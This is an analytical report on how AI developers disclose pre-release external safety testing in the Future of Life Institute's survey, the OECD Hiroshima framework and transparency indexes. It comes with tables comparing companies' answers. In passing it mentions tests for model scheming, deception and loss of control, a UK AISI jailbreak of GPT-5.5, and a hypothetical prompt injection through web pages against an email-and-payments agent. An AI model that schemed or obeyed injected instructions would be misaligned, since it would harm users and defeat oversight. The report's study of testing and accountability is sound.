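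In the published survey, the heading for the part on external testing gives the number of questions as six, but there are seven. The Future of Life Institute probably added the question about independence in 2026 and didn't update the heading or the survey's introduction. The headings of the four parts give 16, 6, 3 and 9 questions, a total of 34. The introduction also gives 34, but the description of the Index's methods gives 35. The contents page of the previous winter's edition, in a Chinese repost of the institute's *FLI AI安全指数*, has the same four headings with the same numbers.

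Companies also answer the independence question for all their testers at once, by selecting every description that applies to any of them. If a company with five testers selects "no financial ties" without explaining, readers can't tell whether this is true of one tester or all five. The institute provides a text box where companies are invited to describe differences between testers.

The institute asks for a list of organisations that "performed relevant tests", but a company may also list consultancies that helped with its own testing. Meta's answer includes Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design, and says their work on biological risks covered threat modelling, designing experiments, testing and interpreting results. A firm that only helped Meta design an experiment would be supplementing Meta's testing, in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, rather than testing the model independently.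 Meta's description doesn't show which firms ran tests, so the number of names in a company's answer is a poor measure of how much external testing it had.

### Answers about the best-treated tester

Companies report only the highest level of access and the longest period of access that any tester had. Suppose an invented company has three testers:

| Tester | Domain | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
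| Ashby | Biological weapons | Helpful-only model | Three days |
| Brook | Manipulation | Filtered product | 30 days |
| Croft | Cyber attack | Filtered product | Two days |

The company would correctly select "helpful-only" for access and "more than three weeks" for duration, but no single tester had both. Ashby had the helpful-only model for far too short a time, while Brook had plenty of time but was testing a product that refuses most dangerous requests. Someone reading the two answers together would probably assume that they describe the same tester. The answers also leave out how weak Croft's test was, the weakest of the three, even though it covered cyber attack, which may be the domain in which this model is most dangerous.

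The institute has a reasonable excuse for asking the questions this way, since companies answer voluntarily and choosing one option takes much less effort than describing every test in full. But a table like the one above would need only one row per tester, and most developers have few enough testers to fill it in quickly. Some testers, especially government institutes, might not want their exact access published, but the company could mark those cells as confidential and complete the rest.

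### One model per company

The questions cover only each company's "currently most capable publicly deployed AI model". This keeps the survey short, but if a company has outsiders test its flagship thoroughly and releases several cheaper models with no external testing, the survey will record only the flagship's testing.

The question also leaves out models that are more capable than the flagship but not publicly available. For Anthropic, the staff used Claude Opus 4.7, which the company considered less capable than Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos was the more important model to ask about because it had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and Anthropic would not release it without strong restrictions.

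It is sometimes unclear which model is the flagship. Google DeepMind answered for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but said elsewhere in the survey that it considers Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. Its more detailed safety report is about Gemini 3 Pro.

The published survey's list of models was already out of date when the Future of Life Institute sent it. The list includes GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.6, while the grading sheets cover GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Muse Spark and GLM-5. The list also omits Mistral, which received the survey in 2026 but isn't among the eight companies in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute probably copied the list from the earlier edition.

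If the companies saw this list above the questions, they had to choose whether to answer for the models on it or, as instructed, for their current best model. Google DeepMind labelled several of its answers "Answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro", and OpenAI named GPT-5.5, so it is clear enough which models they meant. Z.ai answered that it had not commissioned any external tests but didn't name a model. The institute's staff put that answer under GLM-5 in the grading sheet. This is probably correct, although the only Z.ai model on the published list is GLM-4.6.

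The published survey has at least one more error. Google DeepMind's explanation about Gemini 3.1 Pro also appears in OpenAI's column for the question about whether the company released the same version it had evaluated. In the grading sheet, the staff recorded that OpenAI did release the same version. It is therefore safer to check an answer from the published survey against the grading sheets and the company's own documents before quoting it.

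### How answers affect grades

The Future of Life Institute groups 37 indicators into six domains. External testing is one of the six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain. Three others concern the company's own tests: whether it tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to bring them out, and whether it runs experiments on how much the model helps people do dangerous things. The remaining two are independent review of the company's tests and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

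Reviewers read all the evidence for a domain and give each company one letter grade for it, weighting the indicators as they like. The grading scale describes absolute standards, so one company's good grade doesn't lower another's. The grading sheet also quotes relevant parts of the Code of Practice and the American state laws, but only as background. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

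It is therefore impossible to calculate how much a particular answer changed a company's grade. If all the indicators in Risk Assessment had equal weight, external testing would determine one-sixth of that domain's score and one thirty-sixth of the overall score, or about 3%. But one reviewer might consider external testing the domain's most important indicator, while another might largely ignore it because companies choose their own testers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out the weights from the results.

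Averaging limits the effect of external testing on a company's overall score. Grades range from 0 to 4.3 points, and a full letter is worth about one point. If every reviewer raised a company's Risk Assessment grade by a full letter because of its external testing, its overall score would rise by about 0.17 points, or by about 0.03 if only one of five reviewers did so. These changes are small, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished only 0.01 points apart in this edition.

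External testing can also affect a company's grade in a second domain, Information Sharing. Under that domain's grading scale, a company that deserves an A "fully cooperates with external evaluations", so a reviewer could reward the same testing in both domains. Answering the survey is also an indicator in Information Sharing, so a company that reports having no external testers might lose marks in Risk Assessment but gain some in Information Sharing for answering.

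The institute's summary of the reviewers' findings gives some idea of how they used the answers about independence. It criticises the independence of external testing at Google DeepMind and OpenAI because both companies offer to pay testers, as they had disclosed. It also criticises other companies' limited disclosure about governance ties and publication freedom, so those companies gained no advantage by leaving the subject out. If reviewers penalised only the companies that answered the question, companies would quickly learn to leave it blank in future surveys.

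Letting experts choose the weights has advantages over a fixed formula. A formula might give a company a point for each tester it names, and companies would respond by naming more consultancies. An expert can recognise that one test with a helpful-only model is worth more than five with the filtered product. At least one of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, has relevant inside experience from his time as a founding research director at UK AISI. But grades then depend partly on who is on the panel. Robert Trager joined it for this edition, so a company's grade could have changed since the winter even if its external testing hadn't.

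## What have developers answered, and do the answers match their published reports?

The Future of Life Institute has published developers' answers about external testing in the summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of its Index. Most companies that replied reported some external testing, but only OpenAI named its testers every time. The 2026 answers rarely contradict the developers' cards. More often, a company put some facts in its answer and others in its card, so anyone who reads only one will misjudge how much testing took place.

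Three of seven companies replied in summer 2025, five of eight in the winter and five of nine in summer 2026. Cumming called the winter total "a win for transparency". The table gives each company's answer on whether outside organisations tested its flagship model before release.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, five names | Yes, nine names | Yes, seven names |
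| Anthropic | No reply | Yes, two names | Yes, one name |
| Google DeepMind | No reply | Yes, no names | Yes, three names |
| Meta | No reply | No reply | Yes, eight names |
| xAI | No | Yes, no names | No reply |
| Z.ai | Yes, no names | Yes, one name | No |
| DeepSeek | No reply | No reply | No reply |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the Index | No reply | No reply |
| Mistral | Not in the Index | Not in the Index | No reply |

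The winter column comes from a Future of Life Institute grading sheet, so some names in that column may come from system cards rather than survey answers. OpenAI's 2026 total excludes METR, which OpenAI mentioned but which did not test the model directly.

A different set of companies answered each survey, so the totals don't establish a trend. Only OpenAI and Z.ai answered all three. The next table gives the details of the eleven positive answers.

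| Edition and company | Testers | Risk domains | Highest access | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025: OpenAI | UK AISI, US CAISI (under its old name), METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Cyber, biology and chemistry, autonomy, scheming | Helpful-only | 2–3 weeks |
| Summer 2025: Z.ai | No names | None given | Filters off | 3–5 weeks |
| Winter 2025: Anthropic | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Misalignment | Not given | Not given |
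| Winter 2025: OpenAI | UK AISI, US CAISI, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft's AI Red Team | Cyber, biology and chemistry, AI research, deception, jailbreaks and others | Helpful-only | 2–3 weeks |
| Winter 2025: Google DeepMind | No names | Autonomous systems, cyber, weapons of mass destruction, "societal risk" | Filters off | 3–5 weeks |
| Winter 2025: xAI | No names | None given | Helpful-only | Over 5 weeks |
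| Winter 2025: Z.ai | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | "General safety issues" | Helpful-only | Not given |
| Summer 2026: Anthropic | UK AISI | Cyber | Not given | Not given |
| Summer 2026: OpenAI | UK AISI, US CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Cyber, biology and chemistry, scheming, jailbreaks | Helpful-only | 2–3 weeks |
| Summer 2026: Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Cyber, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | Filters off | 2–3 weeks |
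| Summer 2026: Meta | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, loss of control, cyber, biology | Helpful-only | Not given |

Pattern Labs and Irregular are the same company, which changed its name in 2025.

### Answers without names

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the company that declined to name its testers in summer 2025. It selected "yes", the option for companies that had already commissioned testing before release, but its explanation, which the Future of Life Institute published, begins "We intend to share our model with certain independent organizations". Z.ai also reported more than three weeks of access and no query limits, and it selected an option promising to print a tester's report unredacted in the model card, but these answers may describe planned testing.

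In the winter, Z.ai named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to a Chinese government ministry, as an external tester. It said only that the tests covered general safety issues. It also selected the option that all external tests for scheming, cyber attack and situational awareness came before broad internal use, though "general safety issues" would be an odd description of such specialised tests. In 2026 it answered that it had not commissioned any external testing. The academy may have stopped testing Z.ai's models, or Z.ai may have decided that a government body doesn't count as a commissioned tester. Either way, "no" is the most informative of its three answers because it is the only one that makes clear whether the company claims to have had a test.

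xAI went from "no" to "yes" to silence. Its winter answer described the best terms that any company has reported: a helpful-only model for more than five weeks, no logging of the testers' work, and all tests finished before broad internal use. But xAI didn't name any of the testers, so nobody outside the company could ask them whether this was true. In 2026 it failed to reply for the first time since the first edition, and the institute's staff found no external testing specified in the Grok 4.1 card.

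Companies reported longer testing when they didn't name the testers. The three that gave no names (Z.ai in summer 2025, and Google DeepMind and xAI in the winter) all reported more than three weeks, while all four answers that gave both names and a duration reported two to three weeks. Google DeepMind's figure also fell when it began naming testers. Seven answers are too few to prove anything, especially as three are from OpenAI. But a company that names a tester has to worry about that tester reading the answer, so it seems sensible to trust the figures less when the testers are unnamed.

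### Google DeepMind and Meta begin to name testers

In the winter, Google DeepMind described its testers only as civil society and commercial organisations with relevant expertise. It said they had access to "Preview 05-06", the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public had been using the model since March. If the testers had no earlier version, they tested an update before its release but did not test the version first released to the public.

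Google DeepMind's 2026 answer, about Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a clear improvement. The company named three testers and four domains, but didn't specify which testers covered which domains. Apollo Research probably tested for loss of control, since it did similar work for OpenAI and Meta. Readers can't tell who tested for manipulation, or whether the organisation that examined biological weapons knew much about biology. The company also wrote "including" before the three names, so there may have been others.

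Meta had no external testing on record for Llama 4, but it listed eight organisations for Muse Spark. It named a subject for each of the first four: harmful requests for Scale AI, jailbreaks for Handshake AI, deception and loss of control for Apollo Research, and cyber attack for Irregular. The other four may only have helped Meta with its own biological tests, so the number of external testers could be anywhere from four to eight.

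Scale AI is a doubtful choice for a list of independent testers. Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. Meta left the question about independence blank, so its answer doesn't disclose the investment. OpenAI's winter list has a similar problem because it includes Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors.

The same few organisations test models for several companies. In 2026, Apollo Research tested models for three of the four companies that reported external tests, and UK AISI, Irregular and SecureBio each worked with two. This makes models easier to compare, since one team can use similar methods on several of them. But a mistake in one team's methods could affect several companies' results, and if one tester is too busy, several models could go untested.

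### What the 2026 cards add

OpenAI answered all eight of the survey's questions about external testing, Google DeepMind seven, Meta four and Anthropic two. Anthropic linked to its system card and transparency website, so it may have thought repeating their contents was unnecessary.

The next table compares these answers with the cards for the four flagship models, as Future of Life Institute staff summarised them in the grading sheets. The summaries may omit details, so a fact in the "survey only" column could still be in the card.

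| Company and model | In both | Survey only | Card only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI's cyber tests | Testers may publish after company review | UK AISI's alignment tests; the checkpoints and access it had |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research on scheming; SecureBio and US CAISI on biology; Irregular, US CAISI and UK AISI on cyber | Gray Swan and FAR.AI by name; why METR did not test; financial ties; duration; timing | Apollo Research's conclusion; limits on the cyber tests |
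| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | External tests in four domains | All three names; access level; duration; payment | What the tests in each domain involved |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research's tests | Access level; query limits; timing | A summary of Apollo Research's findings |

The Meta row is the least certain, because the staff didn't record which of the other seven names came from the card.

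**Anthropic** understated its external testing in the survey. It listed its testers as "UK AISI - cyber" and gave the links. According to the grading sheet, UK AISI also examined an unreleased checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.7 for behaviour related to misalignment. It ran the model with and without reasoning and could read the full chain of thought. Someone who counted testers and domains from the survey would have missed this misalignment testing, which involved fairly deep access on one of the hardest subjects to test.

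Neither document lists an outside organisation that independently tested Opus 4.7 for biological weapons risks. This gap is important because Anthropic concluded that the model could give relevant help with such weapons and needed strong safeguards. Eleven biology and chemistry experts tried to get such help from the model, and the company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on a test of the model's ability to design biological sequences. The staff didn't count either as external testing, which seems right for Dyno if it was helping with Anthropic's own evaluation.

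**OpenAI** used its answer to explain why METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI wrote that METR had early access but chose not to do so because of limited capacity and because the two organizations were already working on a longer assessment of AI research and loss of control. METR had published a full report on GPT-5, so without this explanation, a reader of the GPT-5.5 card might wonder whether the two had fallen out or OpenAI had refused access. Other companies should include similar explanations, which take only a sentence or two.

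OpenAI listed US CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. Since METR didn't directly test GPT-5.5, the two government institutes are the only direct testers on that list. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular appear only on the list of testers without governance ties. Gray Swan and FAR.AI appear on neither list, and OpenAI didn't explain why.

OpenAI's answer seems inconsistent about what UK AISI tested. In the first paragraph, OpenAI cites the card and credits UK AISI only with cyber tests. In the next, it writes that UK AISI and US CAISI both evaluated the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities. UK AISI may have tested biology and kept the results private, since OpenAI says elsewhere in the survey that some government findings stay internal. But the second paragraph also closely resembles the one OpenAI wrote about o3 a year earlier, so OpenAI may have reused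 the old text without fully updating it. In that case, GPT-5.5 may have received less outside testing of biology than the answer suggests.

The card is more informative about results, which the institute doesn't ask about. Apollo Research found no evidence that the checkpoint it tested posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the comparison models. OpenAI also said the model could process at most 50 or 100 million tokens (fragments of words) in UK AISI's simulated network attacks. Knowing the limit helps readers judge whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

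**Google DeepMind** named the outside testers in one document and described the tests in another. The grading sheets describe outside tests of whether the model would sabotage AI research, could assist with realistic cyber operations, or could contribute to radicalisation or harm democracy. These descriptions appear to come mostly from a longer report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. A reader who wants to know who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for what, has to combine the survey with that earlier model's report and still guess which organisation ran which test.

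The company's answer about the released version is also misleading. When asked whether it released the same version that went through the final safety evaluations, the company chose the option stating that it had made further changes and described all of them in the model's documentation. But it wrote in its explanation that the changes were very minor fine-tuning and that the Gemini 3.1 Pro card did not mention them. It had included such details in the report on Gemini 3 Pro. The institute's staff copied the chosen option into the grading sheet without the explanation, so a reviewer who didn't check the survey would have thought that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were public.

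Meta was the only company to report that its external tests finished before broad internal use. OpenAI reported that its own finished afterwards, as it had in the winter. In their account of the results, the institute's staff wrote that only OpenAI disclosed this timing. This is a mistake, because Meta's answer is in both the survey and the grading sheet. The staff also criticised OpenAI for leaving the period of internal use largely unassessed. That criticism is reasonable but slightly too strong, because tests that finish after internal deployment may have started before it.

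### How reviewers graded the companies

External testing counts towards the Risk Assessment grades below. The winter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Named testers, winter 2025 | Named testers, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | 7 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 3 | C+ | C+ |
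| Meta | 0 | 8 | D | D+ |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | D | D- |
| Z.ai | 1 | 0 | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 0 | D | F |
| Mistral | – | 0 | – | F |

Google DeepMind and Meta were the only companies to name more testers than before, and the only ones whose grades didn't fall. This is weak evidence that naming more testers protected their grades, because Meta also did much more internal testing of Muse Spark than before, and the panel gained a member between the two editions. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud disclosed no external testing in either edition, but their grades still dropped from D to F, so the reviewers may have become stricter.

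Developers with the same letter grade can also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+, but the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI now leads this domain, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". That comment fairly describes the number of organisations that tested Opus 4.7, but it doesn't cover the quality of UK AISI's tests. One tester with full access to the chain of thought may find more than several without it.

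No company received a grade above C+, partly because naming testers can't make up for the lack of outside review. The grading scale reserves an A for companies whose own safety evaluations are independently reviewed, and the staff found no such review at any company. No company had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its 2026 flagship would help someone cause harm. The closest was a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated, but it used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

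Overall grades can make small changes in score look large. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. One passage in the full report still gives the grade as C+.

Z.ai's results suggest that companies gain little by admitting they had no external tests. It got an F for Risk Assessment, the same as three companies that didn't answer the survey. For Information Sharing, where replying is one of ten indicators, it got a D, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which didn't reply. If the institute wants more companies to admit this, it may need to reward them more visibly.

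### Can anyone check the answers?

The institute accepts companies' answers without verifying them. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. Comparing a company's survey answers with its card is a limited check because the company wrote both. If OpenAI reports in both that SecureBio ran biology tests, its accounts are consistent but could still be false.

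Evidence from the tester is much stronger. For example, UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 supports OpenAI's claim that the institute tested its safeguards. Even without a published report, OpenAI and Meta are unlikely to have invented Apollo Research's tests, since Apollo could deny them. The details a developer gives about a test are less reliable, because a tester might not bother to correct a company that rounded 13 days up to "more than two weeks", and a confidentiality agreement might prevent it.

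Companies can also mislead without lying, by answering only the questions that make them look good. Meta answered the questions about access and timing, where its answers were favorable, and left those about independence, duration, logging and publication blank. It may have been short of time, but readers shouldn't assume that the missing answers would have been as favorable.

### Mistral's objection

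Mistral finished last overall in its first appearance in the Index. It told AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV. Mistral develops open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

The objection has some merit, because several questions assume that a developer runs the model on its own servers. Query limits and safety filters matter much less once people can run a model on their own computers and remove the filters. An open model is also easier for outsiders to examine, because after release anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it or study its weights. Mistral gives any researcher deeper access than OpenAI gave its chosen testers, but the survey cannot record this.

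But the objection fails for testing before release. If outsiders find a dangerous ability in a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can add a filter or withdraw the model, whereas Mistral can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability, and it is reasonable to ask Mistral whether anyone outside the company did it. Z.ai, which also releases open models, did answer.

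Mistral could reasonably argue that its models are too weak to need such tests, but an external test would be a good way to support that claim about their abilities.

### What silence shows

A company that doesn't reply to a survey may still have had external tests. Counting non-replies as "no" would have been wrong for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which didn't reply to the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey. Google had already mentioned outside testers in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, and the institute had found evidence for that edition of how Anthropic handled data from external evaluations.

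A developer's silence is still some evidence that it has no external tests, because a company with good tests has an obvious reason to mention them. A reader should therefore lower their estimate after a non-reply, but not to zero. In an invented example, if half of all developers had external tests, and 70% of those replied to the survey but only 30% of the others did, then 30% of the developers that didn't reply would have external tests.

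The estimate should be lower still for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, because the institute's staff also found no public mention of pre-release external testing. This is stronger evidence than the missing survey response, because a company might ignore an advocacy group's questionnaire on principle but would have little reason to leave a favourable test out of its own publications.

The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, are harder to judge. Chinese rules require security assessments before some AI services launch, but no binding national rule covers risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute. Either company could therefore have gone through an official assessment that had little to do with dangerous abilities. Z.ai's winter answer about "general safety issues" might describe a similar assessment.

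xAI's silence is a different case because the company had answered before. Its winter claim was about Grok 4, and it doesn't carry over to Grok 4.1. xAI may have kept the same testers, hired new ones or stopped external testing altogether, and nothing it has published about the newer model allows a reader to choose between these.

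## What do other questionnaires and scorecards ask?

The Future of Life Institute's survey is one of several attempts to get AI developers to describe their safety testing in a common format. The G7 governments also have a questionnaire, academic researchers score companies on how much they disclose, and legislators sometimes write to a company directly. How much the public learns about a test depends greatly on who asks and in what form.

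### The G7 reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's first action includes "independent external testing measures" alongside internal ones. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they follow the code. The OECD has changed the framework's question about external testing with every version.

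| Version | Question about outsiders | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Whether the organisation uses "independent external tests", and how it conducts them | Tick box, then open text |
| Version 1, 2025 | Whether it uses "external independent expertise", and how | Open text |
| Version 2.0, 2026 | Whether it uses "independent third-party red teaming", and whether a national AI safety institute is involved | Tick boxes |

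The OECD's *Pilot phase* questionnaire, due back by 6 September 2024, had the clearest wording. Organisations had to describe how they use independent external tests to judge whether a model is fit to leave development. But the OECD collected those answers only to improve the questionnaire.

In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version with published answers, the question became "Is external independent expertise leveraged for the identification, assessment, and evaluation of risks" and, if so, how. Companies answer in a blank text box, which they also use to explain whether third parties can report risks to them. "Expertise" is broader than "tests", so a company could truthfully answer "yes" if a government institute had access to its model for a month, if a professor read its results, or if a consultant helped its staff write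 test questions.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered

Both companies' first submissions appeared on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers "Yes" to the question and refers to an earlier answer about testing. There, OpenAI names four outside organisations: the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. It says what only two of them tested. Apollo tested the o1 model for scheming, and METR tested the same model for autonomy and AI research. OpenAI doesn't give the access level, duration or payment for any of the four.

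OpenAI gives more detail about the individuals it recruited to attack GPT-4o. More than 100 people, speaking 45 languages between them, had access to various snapshots of the model for several months. Outside organisations seem to get less time, which a reader couldn't tell from this answer alone. In its answers to the AI Safety Index survey that summer, OpenAI said the longest access any tester had was two to three weeks.

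The submission also mentions continuous red-teaming with SpecterOps, a security company that simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. These simulations are a sensible test of OpenAI's defences, but they don't show whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) doesn't name any testers. For external evaluations, Anthropic refers readers to a section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website, and it answers most of the other questions the same way. Anthropic probably saw no point in writing everything out twice, and the hub may well have had more detail than OpenAI's paragraph. But Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, so the OECD's copy doesn't preserve what the company was claiming in April 2025, even though a dated, fixed record is one of the few things an official questionnaire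 can offer that a company's website can't.

The OECD would still treat such an answer as complete. The *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says OECD staff check that an organisation has answered every question and that the links work, but don't assess the substance of the answers.

Both companies also answered for the whole organisation, as the form requires, rather than for a particular model. Organisations are supposed to report every 12 months. OpenAI's next submission appeared on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months after the first, and the company released GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in between. The OECD published 31 submissions that day, so some companies may have sent theirs in much earlier. Even an annual report published on time would be a poor way to find out who tested a recently released model.

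### What the OECD concluded from the first answers

The OECD reviewed submissions from 20 organisations in September 2025. Its announcement of the review (OECD, 2025) reported that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing. A company can do adversarial testing entirely with its own staff, so this finding doesn't show how many of the 20 let outsiders test a model. An OECD post about the review also described collaboration across the field as robust, with joint research, standards work and safety forums, but companies can do all of that without giving outsiders access to an unreleased model.

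Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reported that the answers varied widely, partly because the form was so unstructured. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, list a 23-page submission from Amazon and a 10-page one from the Japanese company ABEJA. Counting external tests in such material requires many judgement calls. For example, OpenAI mentions "collaborations with external organizations, such as cybersecurity firms", which one analyst could reasonably count as external testing and another could reasonably exclude.

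Preparing a submission may have helped participants even if nobody read it. Several told the OECD that the process had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

### Version 2.0 replaces the essay with a tick

The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). It is open to model developers and to companies that build applications on other people's models or just use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Mistral, which didn't answer the AI Safety Index survey. However, the OECD's list of submissions up to 19 November 2026 doesn't include one from Mistral.

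In its press release, OECD (2026) wrote that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices". The new format should help with this, because the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lists "Independent third-party red teaming" among many practices, and the OECD can now count how many participants tick it. The follow-up question about national institutes is also useful, because government testers have fewer commercial reasons to please a developer.

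But a tick conveys very little. The question covers practices "both before and after deployment", so a company can tick the box if outsiders test its models only after release. It can also tick the box if only one of its ten models was tested. The form has no space beside the option for the tester's name, the risk domain, the access level or the duration. A company could give these details in its answer to an open question about how it decides to deploy a model, where the OECD gives independent external testing as an example of evidence, but it isn't required to.

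The OECD's definition of red teaming is a bigger problem. A footnote to the internal red-teaming option defines it as imitating an adversary's attack on "an enterprise's security posture". Taken literally, this covers SpecterOps breaking into OpenAI's network but arguably excludes Apollo Research testing a model for scheming, or SecureBio testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Most AI developers will probably ignore the footnote, but if some follow it, a tick for that option will mean different things for different companies.

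The mix of respondents has changed as well. The 35 submissions published since the launch include one from RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and one from a preparatory school in Korea. The OECD's next review will draw on submissions received by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. If that review reported that, say, 40% of organisations use third-party red-teaming, readers would learn almost nothing from the figure about the developers of the most powerful models. The OECD can avoid this by reporting on model developers separately, since respondents must state their role on the form.

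### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities use a stricter method. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition. The 2023 and 2024 editions shared one set of indicators, 33 of which concerned the model itself. Of these 33, the ones on risk covered whether the developer evaluates its model for harms before release and whether external parties evaluate its risks.

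The scoring in the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is unusually open. For each indicator, the report gives the question, OpenAI's disclosure, the supporting evidence, the reason for the score and an example of an answer that would earn the point. OpenAI got no point for a general description of how it acquires training data, but it did get one for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. That was its only point on the first 29 indicators, which cover data and computing power.

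Two of the scoring rules for training data would work well for external tests. Under the first, a company gets a point for third-party access to its data only if it names at least one organisation that has direct access and is financially independent of the company. If the same rule applied to testing, a developer would get no point for citing "leading outside experts" or a testing firm that it pays. Under the second, which covers payments to data suppliers, a company can get the point by stating that its contract forbids disclosure. A developer that can't name a tester could similarly get the point for saying so and giving the reason, which would be much more informative than leaving the tester out.

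Companies' role in the index has changed with each edition. In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves and let companies contest the scores. In 2024 they asked developers for reports, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 of the 19 they contacted supplied one. Each of those companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which is strong evidence that specific requests can get companies to disclose information they had not published before. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

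| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

Reduced disclosure explains only part of the fall in 2025. In some cases a company stopped disclosing a fact it had published before, but Wan and colleagues also rewrote many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and fewer companies prepared reports. A change in the number of companies with a point for outside evaluation could therefore come from the new criteria, so the three editions don't give a reliable trend on that subject. For 2025, Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to run and disclose many evaluations, but only some let third parties assess their models before deployment.

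A single point can also hide large differences between companies. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, one for rewarding people who report flaws in the AI and one for a policy on keeping and deleting data. So OpenAI gained no point for outside evaluation that Anthropic missed. Yet in the same month, the AI Safety Index listed nine external testers for OpenAI and two for Anthropic. The two indexes may not have covered the same models.

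### Agents have even less on record

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries (56%). Only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations, and that count isn't limited to external tests.

Nearly all of the 30 depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so the underlying model will often have a system card, but that card is only partly relevant. Suppose external testers found a model hard to trick with instructions hidden in web pages, and another company then builds an agent on it that can read a customer's email and make payments. The agent company has added new ways for an attacker to reach the model, and a successful trick now costs the customer money. The company could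 truthfully write that its model "has undergone independent safety testing" even if nobody outside the company had tested the agent.

### Letters from legislators

Unlike a standard questionnaire, a legislator's letter can focus on one gap at one company, as British parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

The signatories asked mostly for promises. If they had asked who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which risks, on what dates and with what access, their questions would have been much harder to answer with a general statement about responsible development, and a refusal would have been more revealing. The letter also had no legal force, and the signatories weren't writing as a parliamentary committee, which could have followed up with a public hearing.

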